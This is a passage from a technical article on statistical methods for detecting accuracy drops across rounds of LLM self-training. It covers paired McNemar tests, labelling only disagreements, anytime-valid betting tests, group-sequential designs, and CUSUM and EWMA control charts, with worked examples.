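Real models usually fall in between. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, 40 comparisons in all. Pairing cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15, and the middle half of the comparisons ranged from 1.60 to 2.75. In the running example the factor is about 2.5. The factor of 2.15 is the gain over treating the two models' scores as independent, which Miller also advises against. Kotawala attributes the larger requirement to Miller's unpaired formula, but the sample-size formula Miller gives is explicitly for a paired analysis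 and subtracts the covariance between the scores.

Comparing models on the same items should help more when they are successive versions of one model than when they are unrelated. On MMLU-Pro, a hard exam-style benchmark of 12,032 questions, Kotawala found that two releases of a model called calme differed by 1.2 points, and that on 3% of questions one was right and the other wrong. Detecting that gap takes about 1,700 questions. Two less closely related models, Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz, differed by 1.9 points, but one was right and the other wrong on 26% of questions, so detecting this larger gap takes about 5,800 questions.

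Some discordance is just noise, however. Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged 8-billion-parameter model with settings that should have made its answers identical, and rounding errors still flipped 1.3% of the marks. Changing the hardware or software raised that to as much as 2.8%. When they sampled the model's answers with a little randomness, about 20% of its marks on MMLU-Pro flipped in each run. Self-training loops often sample answers randomly, so an operator may see many discordant pairs even after a round that changed nothing important.

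If a person supplies the correct answer to each question, a computer can mark any number of attempts against it, so averaging over repeated answers reduces this noise without extra labels. In an illustration by Miller with 198 questions, going from one attempt per version to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. (McNemar's test needs plain right-or-wrong marks, so the operator would use the standard error of the paired differences.)

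The dependence on discordance also makes sample-size software easy to misuse. In Kotawala's example, the two models have accuracies of 65% and 60%, their marks have a correlation of 0.3, and the test is two-sided. The correct sample size is 1,028 shared questions. Someone whose calculator handles only independent samples might multiply its answer by 1 − 0.3 to allow for pairing. That works if the calculator gives the number per group for two independent groups, about 1,470. If it instead gives the number for comparing one sample with a known baseline, 736, the result is 515, half the required number.

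Kotawala says three common tools, including R's *pwr* package, return the smaller number. That seems wrong for *pwr*, whose two-proportion function gives the number for each of two independent groups. Using the paired formula directly avoids the mistake, whichever tools lead to it. Kotawala checked that formula by repeatedly drawing samples of the recommended size from three real comparisons. McNemar's test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the draws, against a target of 80%.

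Pairing doesn't solve the problem of grouped questions if the differences between the two versions cluster by group. In one MMLU-Pro comparison, 433 questions seemed enough to detect a gap of 6.6 points. But the gap came mainly from certain subjects, and correcting for clustering within the benchmark's 14 subjects raised the requirement to 13,621. As before, an operator who cares only about those 14 subjects, and samples at random across all of them, can leave out the correction. But self-training may damage whole topics at once, so it is worth checking which topics the discordant pairs come from.

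### Labelling only the disagreements

So far, people have marked all 216 questions, including about 196 that turn out to give the operator no information about the change. They can skip most of these if a computer first checks where the two versions gave the same answer. If both answer 408 to a multiplication problem, they are either both right or both wrong, and the operator doesn't need to know which to measure the change.

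The disagreement rate, ρ, is the share of questions on which the two versions give different answers. It can be higher than the share of discordant pairs because the versions can give different wrong answers. In the example, both are wrong on 8% of questions, so ρ lies between 9% and 17%. Suppose it is 12%. The operator runs both versions on 216 questions, finds about 26 on which they disagree, and sends only those to the auditors. McNemar's test then gives the same result as it would if all 216 were labelled.

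Alternatively, the operator could keep the budget of 200 labels and screen more questions. At a disagreement rate of 12%, 200 labels cover about 1,670 questions. With 9% of those questions discordant, the operator can detect a drop of 1.8 points, compared with 5.7 points for an ordinary audit of 200 with a known baseline.

Even a half-point drop, which takes about 22,600 labels to detect with a known baseline, might become practical to detect. If only 2% of questions were discordant and the answers differed on 2.5%, the operator would need to run both versions on about 4,900 questions but have people mark only about 125. Those rates are optimistic, since rerunning an unchanged model can flip that many marks. At the example's rates, the operator would need about 2,700 labels.

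Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023), in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, used this shortcut on a real medical product, a neural network that screens heart recordings for atrial fibrillation. Experts reviewed only the 307 of 4,302 recordings on which the old and new networks disagreed, 93% fewer than a full review would require. Musgrove and colleagues combined these reviews with earlier figures for the old network and for how common the condition was, and estimated that the new network correctly cleared 87.5% of recordings without fibrillation. In a second, fully labelled set, it cleared 88.9%.

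The close match is only partly reassuring, because the estimate assumed that the old network cleared 72.7% of such recordings, and it cleared 81.4% in the second set. The improvement there was therefore 7.5 points, while the first analysis implied 14.8. Labelling the recordings on which the two networks disagree measures only the change in accuracy. Calculating the new network's accuracy also requires a figure for the old network from another source, and that figure may not hold for the new data.

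### Certificates without labels

Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, develops the shortcut into a full protocol called DISCERN. It starts from a simple bound. Accuracy can change only through questions on which the answers differ, so the drop can't be larger than the disagreement rate:

|δ| ≤ ρ

If the versions disagree on 3% of inputs, the new one can be at most 3 points worse, even if it is wrong every time they disagree. An operator with a 5-point tolerance could therefore accept it without any labels. The disagreement rate ρ has to be estimated, but this takes only computing time. In the simplest case, if the versions agree on all 59 inputs in a random sample, the operator can be 95% confident that ρ is below 5%.

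When ρ is too large for this, DISCERN labels a random selection of the disagreements. It gives more weight to those that were less likely to be selected, which keeps the estimate of δ unbiased. It then either certifies that the drop is below the tolerance ε, reports that accuracy has fallen, or keeps collecting data. It uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the operator checks them. A model may help choose which disagreements to label, and a bad choice wastes labels but doesn't invalidate the result. However, the guarantee fails if the choice depends on whether the answer was right, as it would if an item were sent to the auditors because a user complained about it.

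Balachandran also works out how the number of labels grows. Each question's score has a variance of at most ρ, so measuring the drop to within ε takes a number of questions proportional to ρ/ε². An auditor who labels them all needs that many labels. An auditor who labels only the disagreements needs a fraction ρ of them, which is proportional to

ρ²/ε²

The saving is therefore a factor of about 1/ρ, and the 26 labels instead of 216 are an instance of it.

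No method can manage with substantially fewer labels. Two situations can have the same inputs and the same answers from both versions but different correct labels. In one, the two versions are right equally often when they disagree. In the other, the old version is right more often, by just enough to produce a drop of ε. Only labels on disagreements can distinguish the two situations. Each label acts like a coin toss, and telling a fair coin from one with a bias proportional to ε/ρ takes a number of tosses proportional to (ρ/ε)². Balachandran proves that DISCERN matches this limit up to logarithmic factors.

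These formulas show how the required number of labels grows, but they leave out constants, so they don't give the actual number needed. In the experiments, at a tolerance of 1 point, the number of labels rose in proportion to ρ, not ρ². Balachandran attributes this to a second term in the bound, which dominates at realistic sample sizes.

The experiments covered 785 pairs of old and new models. In 715 of them, only the final classifying layer changed, on top of fixed features from text, documents or images. The other 70 came from small fine-tunes of Pythia language models (160 million to 1.4 billion parameters) that sorted film reviews by sentiment or news stories by topic. All the data already had labels, so Balachandran could replay each audit and check whether its result was correct.

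In the main set of classifier-layer experiments, with a 1-point tolerance, 56% of 1,672 audits of harmless updates ended in a certificate without any labels. In the 163 of these audits where the two versions disagreed on more than 1% of inputs, DISCERN needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling every input and using the same kind of interval. The protocol also caught 651 of 660 test runs in which true accuracy had fallen by 2 points or more, and raised no false alarms in 2,406 opportunities.

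The 56% depends heavily on which updates Balachandran chose. The harmless ones, such as retraining with a new random seed or storing the model's numbers at lower precision, typically changed at most 0.05% of answers. A round of self-training is supposed to change answers, and with 12% disagreement and a 5-point tolerance, the operator in the example would never get a certificate without labels. The closest cases to a bad self-training round were models retrained on partly wrong labels, but the experimenters inserted those errors themselves and never trained a model on its own answers.

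Disagreement between two versions is easy to measure, but a high level doesn't reliably show that accuracy has fallen. In Kübler and colleagues' results, two compressed versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model flipped 8.7% and 9.0% of the marks, yet the first lost no accuracy and the second lost 0.8 points. Low disagreement can prove that a round did little harm, but when disagreement is high, people still have to check which version is right.

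### When answers can't be matched

The main guarantee requires that identical answers always get identical marks, and the saving requires that many answers be identical. Multiple-choice answers, categories and numbers suit both requirements, as do the mathematics loops described earlier if auditors mark only the final answer. If they also mark the reasoning, two solutions that both end in 408 may deserve different marks.

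The guarantee does not cover free text judged for quality. Two good summaries of a report will almost never match word for word, so ρ is close to 100% and auditors can skip almost no items. Balachandran extends the bound to some smoothly varying numerical scores but leaves open-ended text unsolved, and the experiments include no models trained on human preferences. An operator could use another model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but every false match could hide a change from the auditors.

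McNemar's test still works for free text if people mark each answer right or wrong. But they must judge two answers per question, so 216 questions take 432 verdicts. That is fewer than the 538 verdicts required for the new version alone when the baseline comes from a separate audit of the same size, but the reduction is much smaller than for answers a computer can match.

Comparing versions also can't reveal mistakes they share. If both versions answer 308 to 17 × 24 (the correct answer is 408), their answers agree, so no auditor sees the item. That is fine for measuring a change, but an operator who labels only disagreements for many rounds may lose track of how accurate the model is. Labelling a random sample of the agreements as well would prevent this.

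A model could lose almost 10 points over ten rounds even if each round passes with a certified drop of less than 1 point. The operator therefore also has to decide whether to compare each new version with the previous one or with a frozen baseline.

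## Can labelling stop early without causing more false alarms?

All the audits so far fix the number of labels in advance. This can waste labels, because if the first ten questions show that the model has collapsed, the other 190 are unnecessary. An operator who sees 26 wrong answers in 200 may also want to label more, but an ordinary test loses its false-alarm guarantee if the decision to continue depends on the result.

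Sequential tests let labelling stop early without causing more false alarms. In the running example, they finish somewhat sooner on average than a fixed-size audit when the drop is real. However, the operator has to plan for a larger audit in case the evidence builds up slowly.

### Why repeated checking causes false alarms

Suppose the old and new versions are equally accurate, so each discordant pair is equally likely to favour either one, and the operator runs the exact one-sided McNemar test after each one. The first possible alarm comes after five discordant pairs, if all five favour the old version, which has a probability of 1/32, or 3.1%.

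The next chance for an alarm comes after eight pairs, if at least seven favour the old version. Some of those sequences have already set off the alarm at five pairs. The additional alarms come from sequences in which exactly one of the eight pairs favours the new version and that pair is among the first five. These make up 5 of the 256 equally likely sequences, so they add 2.0% and bring the total false-alarm rate to 5.1%, which is over the limit. By 20 pairs the total is 9.9%, whereas a single test at 20 pairs would have a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. With the mid-p version of the test, the total reaches 16.5%.

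Each check of an ordinary test gives random variation another chance to cross the alarm threshold, so with unlimited data a false alarm becomes practically certain. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) reports that the false-alarm rate of an ordinary test climbed towards 100% under repeated checking, in 10,000 simulated comparisons of two identical options, each with a 10% success rate. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022), two ordinary tests gave 64 and 57 false alarms in 100 simulations with no real difference, while a sequential test gave none.

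Researchers often decide whether to collect more data after checking if their results are significant. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, cite an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted doing this.

### Wald's test

Abraham Wald worked out the classic solution, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. It compares two specific hypotheses by tracking how much more probable the data are under one than under the other.

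In the example, an unchanged model would split the discordant pairs evenly, while the degraded one would favour the old version in 7 out of 9. A pair that favours the old version therefore multiplies the ratio by (7/9)/(1/2), or 1.56, and a pair that favours the new one multiplies it by (2/9)/(1/2), or 0.44. The ratio starts at 1, and labelling stops when it crosses either of two limits:

- at (1 − β)/α = 0.80/0.05 = 16 or above, the operator concludes that accuracy has fallen
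- at β/(1 − α) = 0.20/0.95 = 0.21 or below, the operator concludes that it has not

With early stopping, an exact calculation shows that the audit collects an average of about 14 discordant pairs if the drop is real and about 9 if accuracy is unchanged. The fixed-size audit collects 19 or 20 in either case. The error rates with early stopping are about 4% for false alarms and 15% for misses, a little better than planned, because the ratio usually jumps past a limit instead of landing on it.

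The test is very efficient if the operator has guessed the size of the drop correctly. But if accuracy has dropped by only 2 points, with the same 9% of questions discordant, the ratio tends to fall and the test usually passes the model.

The promised false-alarm rate also depends on stopping at the lower limit. If the operator keeps labelling after reaching it, the rate could rise to 1/16, or 6.25%. To keep the option of continuing, the operator can drop the lower limit and raise the upper one to 1/α, or 20. *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) describes tests of this kind as Wald's test with β set to zero. They catch every real drop if the operator keeps labelling long enough, but how long that takes is unknown.

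### Betting against the null hypothesis

Ramdas and colleagues present the modern version as a gambling game. A sceptic starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that accuracy has not fallen. Before each discordant pair, the sceptic stakes half of their current wealth on the old version. If the pair favours the old version, their wealth is multiplied by 1.5, and otherwise by 0.5. After a pairs for the old version and b for the new one, it stands at

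1.5^a × 0.5^b

If accuracy hasn't changed, the two outcomes are equally likely and the average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1. If the new version is better, the average is below 1. Either way, the next bet cannot raise the sceptic's expected wealth, whatever has happened so far. Choosing when to stop cannot raise it either, for the same reason that no betting system makes money on average at a fair roulette wheel.

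This limits how often the sceptic can get rich by luck. Suppose they stop as soon as their wealth reaches 20, and let q be the probability that this ever happens. Those cases contribute at least 20q to their expected wealth, and the other cases can't offset this because wealth is never negative. Expected wealth is at most 1, so 20q ≤ 1 and q is at most 5%. More generally, under the null hypothesis, the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Jean Ville proved this in 1939, and it is now called Ville's inequality.

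The operator can therefore look after every label, stop for lunch or for good, or buy more labels later, and the false-alarm rate stays below 5%. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid and the running wealth an e-process. (The formal definition of an e-process is slightly broader and also covers the lowest wealth across several games played at once.)

The sceptic needs at least eight discordant pairs to reach a wealth of 20, because seven wins in a row bring it to 17.1 and eight to 25.6. If accuracy is unchanged, the sceptic has a 2.1% chance of reaching 20 within the first 20 pairs, while the ordinary test, checked just as often, has a 9.9% chance of a false alarm over the same pairs.

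If accuracy has really fallen from 90% to 85%, the logarithm of the sceptic's wealth grows on average by

(7/9)·ln 1.5 + (2/9)·ln 0.5 = 0.161

per discordant pair. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, estimate the average stopping time by dividing ln(1/α) by this growth rate. Here that is 3.00/0.161, or about 19 discordant pairs. The true average is nearer 20, since wealth usually overshoots the limit, and at 9% discordance that takes about 220 shared questions.

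### How much to bet

The stake plays the same role as the assumed drop in a sample-size calculation. Sokolova and Sokolov give the stake that makes wealth grow fastest, which in the example is (7 − 2)/(7 + 2), or 5/9. This stake multiplies wealth by 1.56 or 0.44, the same factors as in Wald's test, so Wald's ratio is the wealth of a sceptic who guessed the drop correctly. A stake of one half works almost as well.

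A stake of one half is far too large for detecting a smaller drop. At that stake, the sceptic's wealth grows in the long run only if the old version wins more than 63% of the discordant pairs, which at 9% discordance means a drop of more than 2.4 points. If accuracy has fallen by 2 points, the sceptic's wealth tends towards zero even though the model has got worse. The best stake for a 2-point drop would be 2/9, and even then detection would take about 120 discordant pairs, or over 1,300 questions.

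An operator who doesn't know what drop to expect can divide the starting wealth among several stakes, or adjust the stake as results come in. The guarantee still holds as long as they set each stake before seeing the pair it applies to. Staking everything is a mistake because one loss would bring wealth to zero, and no later evidence could restore it.

The order of the labels matters too. Suppose a round makes the model better at mathematics and worse at law by the same amount. If the auditors label all the law questions first, the sceptic can reach 20 even though overall accuracy hasn't changed. Shuffling the questions beforehand prevents this.

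### Confidence sequences

The betting test can raise an alarm, but it can't show that accuracy has held. For that, the operator needs an interval, and the confidence sequences in Balachandran's DISCERN protocol provide one. A 95% confidence sequence has one interval for each sample size, and there is a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. An ordinary 95% interval has that probability of containing the true value only at a single sample size chosen in advance.

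The construction uses many sceptics, each betting against a different candidate value, and the interval consists of the values whose sceptic has not yet reached 20. Suppose 15 of the first 20 discordant pairs favour the old version. The ordinary Wilson interval for the old version's true share of wins runs from 53% to 89%, which excludes 50%, the value for no change. A confidence sequence that spreads its bets evenly over all possible shares gives 42% to 95%, which still includes 50%.

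The operator can compute a confidence sequence for the drop and stop labelling as soon as the whole interval lies above zero, which shows a decline, or below the tolerance, which shows that any decline is acceptable.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) applied this approach to machine-learning models before the recent work on self-improvement, in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They studied a fixed model whose inputs change after release. They compute an upper limit for the model's original error rate from a labelled sample, then update a lower limit for its current error rate as new labels arrive. The alarm goes off when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance, so harmless changes in the inputs don't trigger it. They ruled out Wald's test because it requires knowing the distribution of the data under both hypotheses.

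In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas fed a digit-recognition network distorted images in batches of 50, with a tolerance of 10 points. Of the distortions they tried, only shifting the digits across the image was consistently harmful, although it looks the mildest to a human.

The method is slow for small drops because the two limits come from separate samples. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, 1,000 labels on the original data left a margin of about 2.5 points. With a similar margin, the operator in our example would have to show that the new error rate is above 12.5%, even with zero tolerance. Since the true rate is 15%, that would probably take well over 1,000 labels. Betting on discordant pairs is much faster if the old version can still answer the new questions.

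### What early stopping costs

The sceptic needs more lopsided results than an ordinary test does. A split of 15 to 5 is enough for the exact McNemar test, but it brings the sceptic's wealth to only 13.7, and the sceptic needs 16 to 4. If the operator labels at most 200 shared questions, betting half catches the five-point drop 57% of the time, compared with 79% for a single mid-p test. To catch it 80% of the time, betting half needs a limit of about 310 questions.

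Other comparisons show a larger loss. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) gives a standard example with 100 observations, in which an ordinary test has 91% power. A Wald-type sequential test has 79% power even when tuned to the true effect, and 47% if it must estimate the effect as data arrive. On MMLU-Pro, Kotawala found that an anytime-valid paired test needed 2.15 times as many questions as a fixed-size one, which is about the factor by which pairing typically reduces the number of questions needed.

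These figures are the largest samples an operator has to plan for, but most audits of a badly damaged model end well before that. *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022) reports that anytime-valid tests needed a larger maximum sample than fixed-size tests, but their average sample was no larger and sometimes smaller. In a worked example in *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022), a fixed-size test needed 2,676 observations, while the sequential test stopped after 1,806 on average.

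An operator who runs out of budget with a wealth of 13.7 has some evidence of a drop, but not enough to raise the alarm. They can buy more labels next week and continue from 13.7, which an ordinary test doesn't permit. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) offers another option, which is to stop and raise the alarm at random with probability 13.7/20, or 68%. This keeps the false-alarm rate within 5%, though few operators would want to justify halting training on a random draw.

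### A few planned looks

Medical trials usually take a middle course called a group-sequential design. The investigators decide in advance how many times to look at the data, and at each look they use a stricter threshold than a single look would need. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts an early calculation by McPherson. Ten unadjusted looks raise a 5% false-alarm rate to nearly 20%, and a threshold of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%.

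For two equally spaced looks, the bell-curve approximation gives a threshold of 3.0% at each. In the example, the operator would test after 121 shared questions and, if there is no alarm, again after 242. Here is how the designs compare when each aims for 80% power and 9% of questions are discordant:

| Design | Largest audit | Average if accuracy fell to 85% | Average if accuracy held |
|---|---|---|---|
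| Fixed size | 216 | 216 | 216 |
| Two planned looks | 242 | 182 | 238 |
| Betting half, checked after every pair | 310 | 190 | 305 |
| Wald's test | no limit | 155 | 100 |

Two planned looks do slightly better than betting in every column. Sokolova and Sokolov found a similar pattern in a simulated drug trial with 20 looks and a 2.5% limit on false alarms. A group-sequential design had 86.1% power and the betting test had 72.3%, while unadjusted tests gave false alarms in 13% to 15% of trials. With continuous checking, the betting test had more power than the group-sequential design.

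Group-sequential designs lose their guarantee if the operator adds unplanned looks or continues past the planned end. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) recommends them for evaluating models, where the number of looks is easy to fix in advance. On results from 206 models that process images and text, stopping once the margin of error reached 2.5 points saved 80% of the evaluation cost. Most of that saving comes from accepting a rougher estimate, and the benchmark was far larger than any human audit.

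Early stopping saves the operator in the example a modest amount of labelling. If people mark only the disagreements, the betting audit takes about 23 labels on average instead of 26. For free text, it takes about 380 verdicts instead of 432. The savings are much larger when the damage is severe. If the new version answers "1" to everything, nearly every question the old version gets right becomes a discordant pair, and the sceptic reaches 20 after about nine questions.

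### Predicting the final result

Two recent papers argue that an operator with a fixed budget can allow early stopping and give up almost nothing. Koning and van Meer start from an ordinary test planned for a fixed number of observations. At each step, they calculate the probability that this test will end in an alarm, given the data so far and assuming the null hypothesis holds for the remaining observations.

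Suppose the plan is to collect 20 discordant pairs and raise the alarm if at least 15 favour the old version. If the first 16 pairs split 14 to 2 in favour of the old version, it needs only one more win in the last four, which would happen 15 times out of 16 if each pair were a fair coin flip. The operator could reasonably stop labelling and raise the alarm. Koning and van Meer cite an older result that stopping whenever the fair-coin probability of reaching the threshold exceeds γ raises the false-alarm rate from α to at most α/γ. Stopping at 90% would therefore raise the exact test's false-alarm rate from 2.1% to at most 2.3%.

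*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) sets the threshold by simulation instead. To match the power of a fixed-size test, its test needed a maximum sample only about 2% larger. When there was a real effect, it stopped about 20% to 25% earlier on average. In one example, its test had 91% power, compared with 90% for the fixed-size test and 44% for a betting test.

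The main limitation is that the test must have a planned end. Koning and van Meer show how to continue past it by using the current probability as the false-alarm limit for a follow-up test, but the operator has to start the follow-up before the original test ends without an alarm. Prediction looks like the better choice for an operator who knows the budget of each audit, while betting suits one who may want to add labels indefinitely.

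### PACE

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) puts a betting test inside a self-improvement loop that edits a model's instructions without retraining the model. In each round, a second model proposes an edit, and a rule determines whether to keep it, which is called committing the edit. The usual rule is to commit any edit that raises the score on a small development set.

PACE reverses the direction of the bets used so far. The sceptic stakes half their wealth on the new version, and the loop commits the edit only if wealth reaches 20. The loop therefore needs evidence that an edit helps before committing it, as in the improvement test described earlier.

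The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and the same 40 development questions in every round. A separate set of 120 questions, which the rule never saw, served to check each commit. A commit counted as false if accuracy on those 120 questions didn't rise. In the controlled test, ZayxShawn planted one harmful instruction, so that removing it was a large improvement, and ran the loop on school mathematics problems with five random seeds:

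| Model | Rule | Commits per run | False commits | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Keep if the score rose | 3.4 | 42% | 57 points |
| 1.5B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 57 points |
| 3B | Keep if the score rose | 3.0 | 30% | 54 points |
| 3B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 74 points |

PACE also used about 18% fewer evaluations. In a second test, the models answered with some randomness and no large improvement was available. The usual rule committed 13 to 21 edits per run, of which 72% to 100% were false. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy under that rule. PACE committed less than one edit per run, and accuracy hardly changed.

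These results are strong evidence against committing every change that raises the score. They are weaker evidence for betting in particular, because an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions also made no false commits in the controlled test and was about as cautious in the second, and because the planted improvement was very large.

PACE had to be tested on a large effect because 40 questions give it very little power. If each question counts once per edit, the eight wins needed for a commit mean a gain of at least 20 points on the development set. When ZayxShawn planted a milder instruction, whose removal was worth 18 points, PACE gained 14 of those points on average. An edit worth 2 points would have almost no chance of being committed. ZayxShawn acknowledges this and advises against the method when real gains are likely to be tiny and missing one matters a lot, which may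 be true of many self-training loops.

The proof behind PACE assumes that every discordant pair is fair given the earlier ones. Reusing the same 40 questions to guide later edits may violate that assumption. Even if it holds, the 5% limit applies to each edit separately, so a run that tests 100 useless edits could still accept five of them on average. False alarms accumulate in the same way for an operator who audits every round at a 5% false-alarm rate.

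## How is a slow decline over many rounds detected?

Suppose the model loses one point in every round instead of five points at once. Ten rounds take it from 90% to 80%, but the loss in any single round is too small for an audit of 200 labels to detect. To detect the decline, the operator can compare each new version with a frozen baseline, or combine the evidence from successive audits in a control chart, which plots a statistic over time with an alarm limit. In this example, most of the benefit comes from the frozen baseline. Control charts matter more when the loss is small and lasting.

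### Why comparing neighbouring versions fails

With 200 labels, a measured accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about two points, and the difference between two such measurements has a standard error of about three, so a one-point loss is hard to distinguish from noise. If the operator tests each round against the one before at a 5% false-alarm rate, a one-point drop triggers the alarm only about 9% of the time. Catching that drop four times out of five would take about 11,600 labels per round. Even if both versions answer the same questions, and only one version is right on 3% of them, it would still take about 1,850.

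Approving updates with a non-inferiority test has a worse problem, because quality can decline even when every test result is correct. An update that lowers quality by one point is within a tolerance of five, so it should pass. If the operator then compares the next update with this one, that update is allowed to lose up to another five points.

Medical statisticians call this bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied it in software that a manufacturer keeps updating. They simulated a diagnostic model scored on sensitivity, the share of sick patients it flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if neither score fell by more than 5 points and at least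 one rose. In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one score by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which score fell. Each update was acceptable, but any two in a row lowered both scores.

In a second simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 steps and then alternately declined and improved. The table gives the final scores under four policies. (Sensitivity and specificity ended up within half a point of each other, so one figure stands for both.)

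| An update has to be acceptable compared with | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| the last approved version | 72% | 80% |
| the first version | 78% | 75% |
| every version approved so far | 78% | 80% |
| (no updates allowed) | 79% | 70% |

In the first simulation, comparing each update with the last approved version let through about nine updates, and the model lost seven points. Comparing with the first version prevented that but did badly in the second simulation, because a model that had improved by ten points could lose most of that gain and still compare well with the first version.

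Feng and colleagues therefore compare each candidate with every version approved so far. They test against the oldest first and stop at the first failure, so they don't have to divide the permitted error rate among the comparisons. This policy accepts real improvements more slowly. When every proposal was a large improvement, scores averaged about 75% over the run, compared with 77% when candidates were compared only with the last approved version.

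### What a frozen baseline changes

The simplest way to detect a slow decline in a self-training loop is to keep a copy of the starting model and compare later models with it. Losses add up when measured against a fixed reference, so the audit becomes more likely to detect the decline as it grows. If the operator knows the starting accuracy was 90% and raises the alarm at 28 wrong answers in 200, the chance of an alarm is 37% in round 3, 68% in round 5 and 99% in round 10.

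Keeping the old model is better than keeping only its score. By round 5 the loop has lost five points. If the frozen model answers the same 200 questions as the current one, and 9% of the pairs are discordant, the mid-p test detects the drop 79% of the time. The comparison is fair even if the questions have become harder or the auditors stricter since the start, because both models face the same questions and auditors. Either change would distort a comparison with the old score of 90%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) similarly criticizes methods for controlling error rates over a long series of approvals, because they work only if the data come from the same distribution throughout.

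The frozen version becomes less useful over time. As the model in the loop changes, it disagrees with the frozen version on more questions, so people have more disagreements to mark, and improvements on some questions hide more of the losses on others. Comparison with the frozen version also can't reveal the loss of gains made after it was frozen, as in the second simulation by Feng and colleagues. An operator whose model has clearly improved should freeze the improved version too and compare later ones with both.

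Even with a frozen baseline, each audit so far uses only the current round's 200 labels. Rounds 3 and 4 may each have produced a few more errors than expected, but a test of round 5 alone doesn't include those errors.

### CUSUM

A CUSUM, or cumulative sum, keeps a running score of the evidence that accuracy has dropped. Moustakides, in *Optimality of the CUSUM Procedure in Continuous Time*, traces it to work by Page in 1954. Each label adds the logarithm of how much more likely it would be from the degraded model than from the unchanged one. With 90% and 85% accuracy, these weights are

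- ln(0.15/0.10) = +0.405 for a wrong answer
- ln(0.85/0.90) = −0.057 for a right answer

This is the logarithm of the ratio in Wald's test, with one change. Whenever the sum would go below zero, the operator sets it back to zero:

S ← max(0, S + weight of the new label)

Without the reset, a model that did well for 20 rounds would build up a large negative score, and a later drop would have to cancel that score before anyone noticed. The reset also removes Wald's lower limit, since monitoring never stops to conclude that the model is fine.

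If the labels arrive in batches of 200, the operator can update the sum once per round. A round with x wrong answers changes it by 0.405x − 0.057(200 − x). An unchanged model averages 20 wrong answers, which lowers the sum by about 2.2 per round, while the degraded model averages 30, which raises it by about 2.5. The sum rises only when a round has about 25 or more wrong answers, so it still tends to fall after a drop in accuracy of less than about 2.3 points.

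### EWMA

An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, smooths the results instead. If x_t is the number of wrong answers in round t, the average is

z_t = λ·x_t + (1 − λ)·z_(t−1)

The weighted average starts at the expected 20. With λ = 0.25, the latest round has a weight of 25%, the one before it 19%, the one before that 14%, and so on. A smaller λ gives older rounds more weight, which suits the chart to detecting small losses, while λ = 1 tests each round alone.

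If one round's count has variance σ², the variance of the average is

σ²·[λ/(2 − λ)]·[1 − (1 − λ)^(2t)]

For an unchanged model, σ² is 200 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18. As the last bracket approaches 1, the variance settles at 18/7, which gives a standard deviation of 1.6 wrong answers. The standard deviation for a single round is 4.2, so the alarm limit can be much closer to 20 than with one round.

### Ten rounds by hand

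The invented series below comes from a loop that loses one point per round. The alarm limits are 31 wrong answers for a single round, 3 for the CUSUM and 23.5 for the EWMA. At each limit, an unchanged model triggers roughly one false alarm in 100 rounds. Bold marks the first alarm.

| Round | True accuracy | Wrong answers in 200 | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 23 | 0 | 20.8 |
| 2 | 88% | 22 | 0 | 21.1 |
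| 3 | 87% | 27 | 1.07 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 86% | 25 | 1.22 | 23.2 |
| 5 | 85% | 30 | **3.68** | **24.9** |
| 6 | 84% | 29 | 5.68 | 25.9 |
| 7 | 83% | **33** | 9.53 | 27.7 |
| 8 | 82% | 38 | 15.68 | 30.3 |
| 9 | 81% | 35 | 20.45 | 31.4 |
| 10 | 80% | 41 | 28.00 | 33.8 |

In round 3, for example, the CUSUM rises by 0.405 × 27 − 0.057 × 173 = 1.07, and the EWMA becomes 0.25 × 27 + 0.75 × 21.06 = 22.5. Both charts raise the alarm in round 5, two rounds before any single round is bad enough to raise it alone. A test comparing each round with the previous one would raise the alarm only if the number of wrong answers jumped by about ten. The largest jump here is six, so that test never detects the decline.

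The CUSUM also gives a rough idea of when the trouble started. It was last at zero after round 2, so version 2 is a natural one to go back to. In the three rounds since then, 82 of 600 answers were wrong, which puts accuracy at about 86%. (Such estimates tend to be too pessimistic, because the alarm is more likely to go off after an unlucky sample.)

### Average run length and the alarm limit

A control chart that runs for long enough will eventually raise a false alarm, so designers usually consider its average run length, which is the expected number of rounds before an alarm. This should be long while the model is unchanged and short after a drop. If each round is tested separately, the average run length while the model is unchanged is one divided by the false-alarm rate, so testing at 5% gives 20 rounds.

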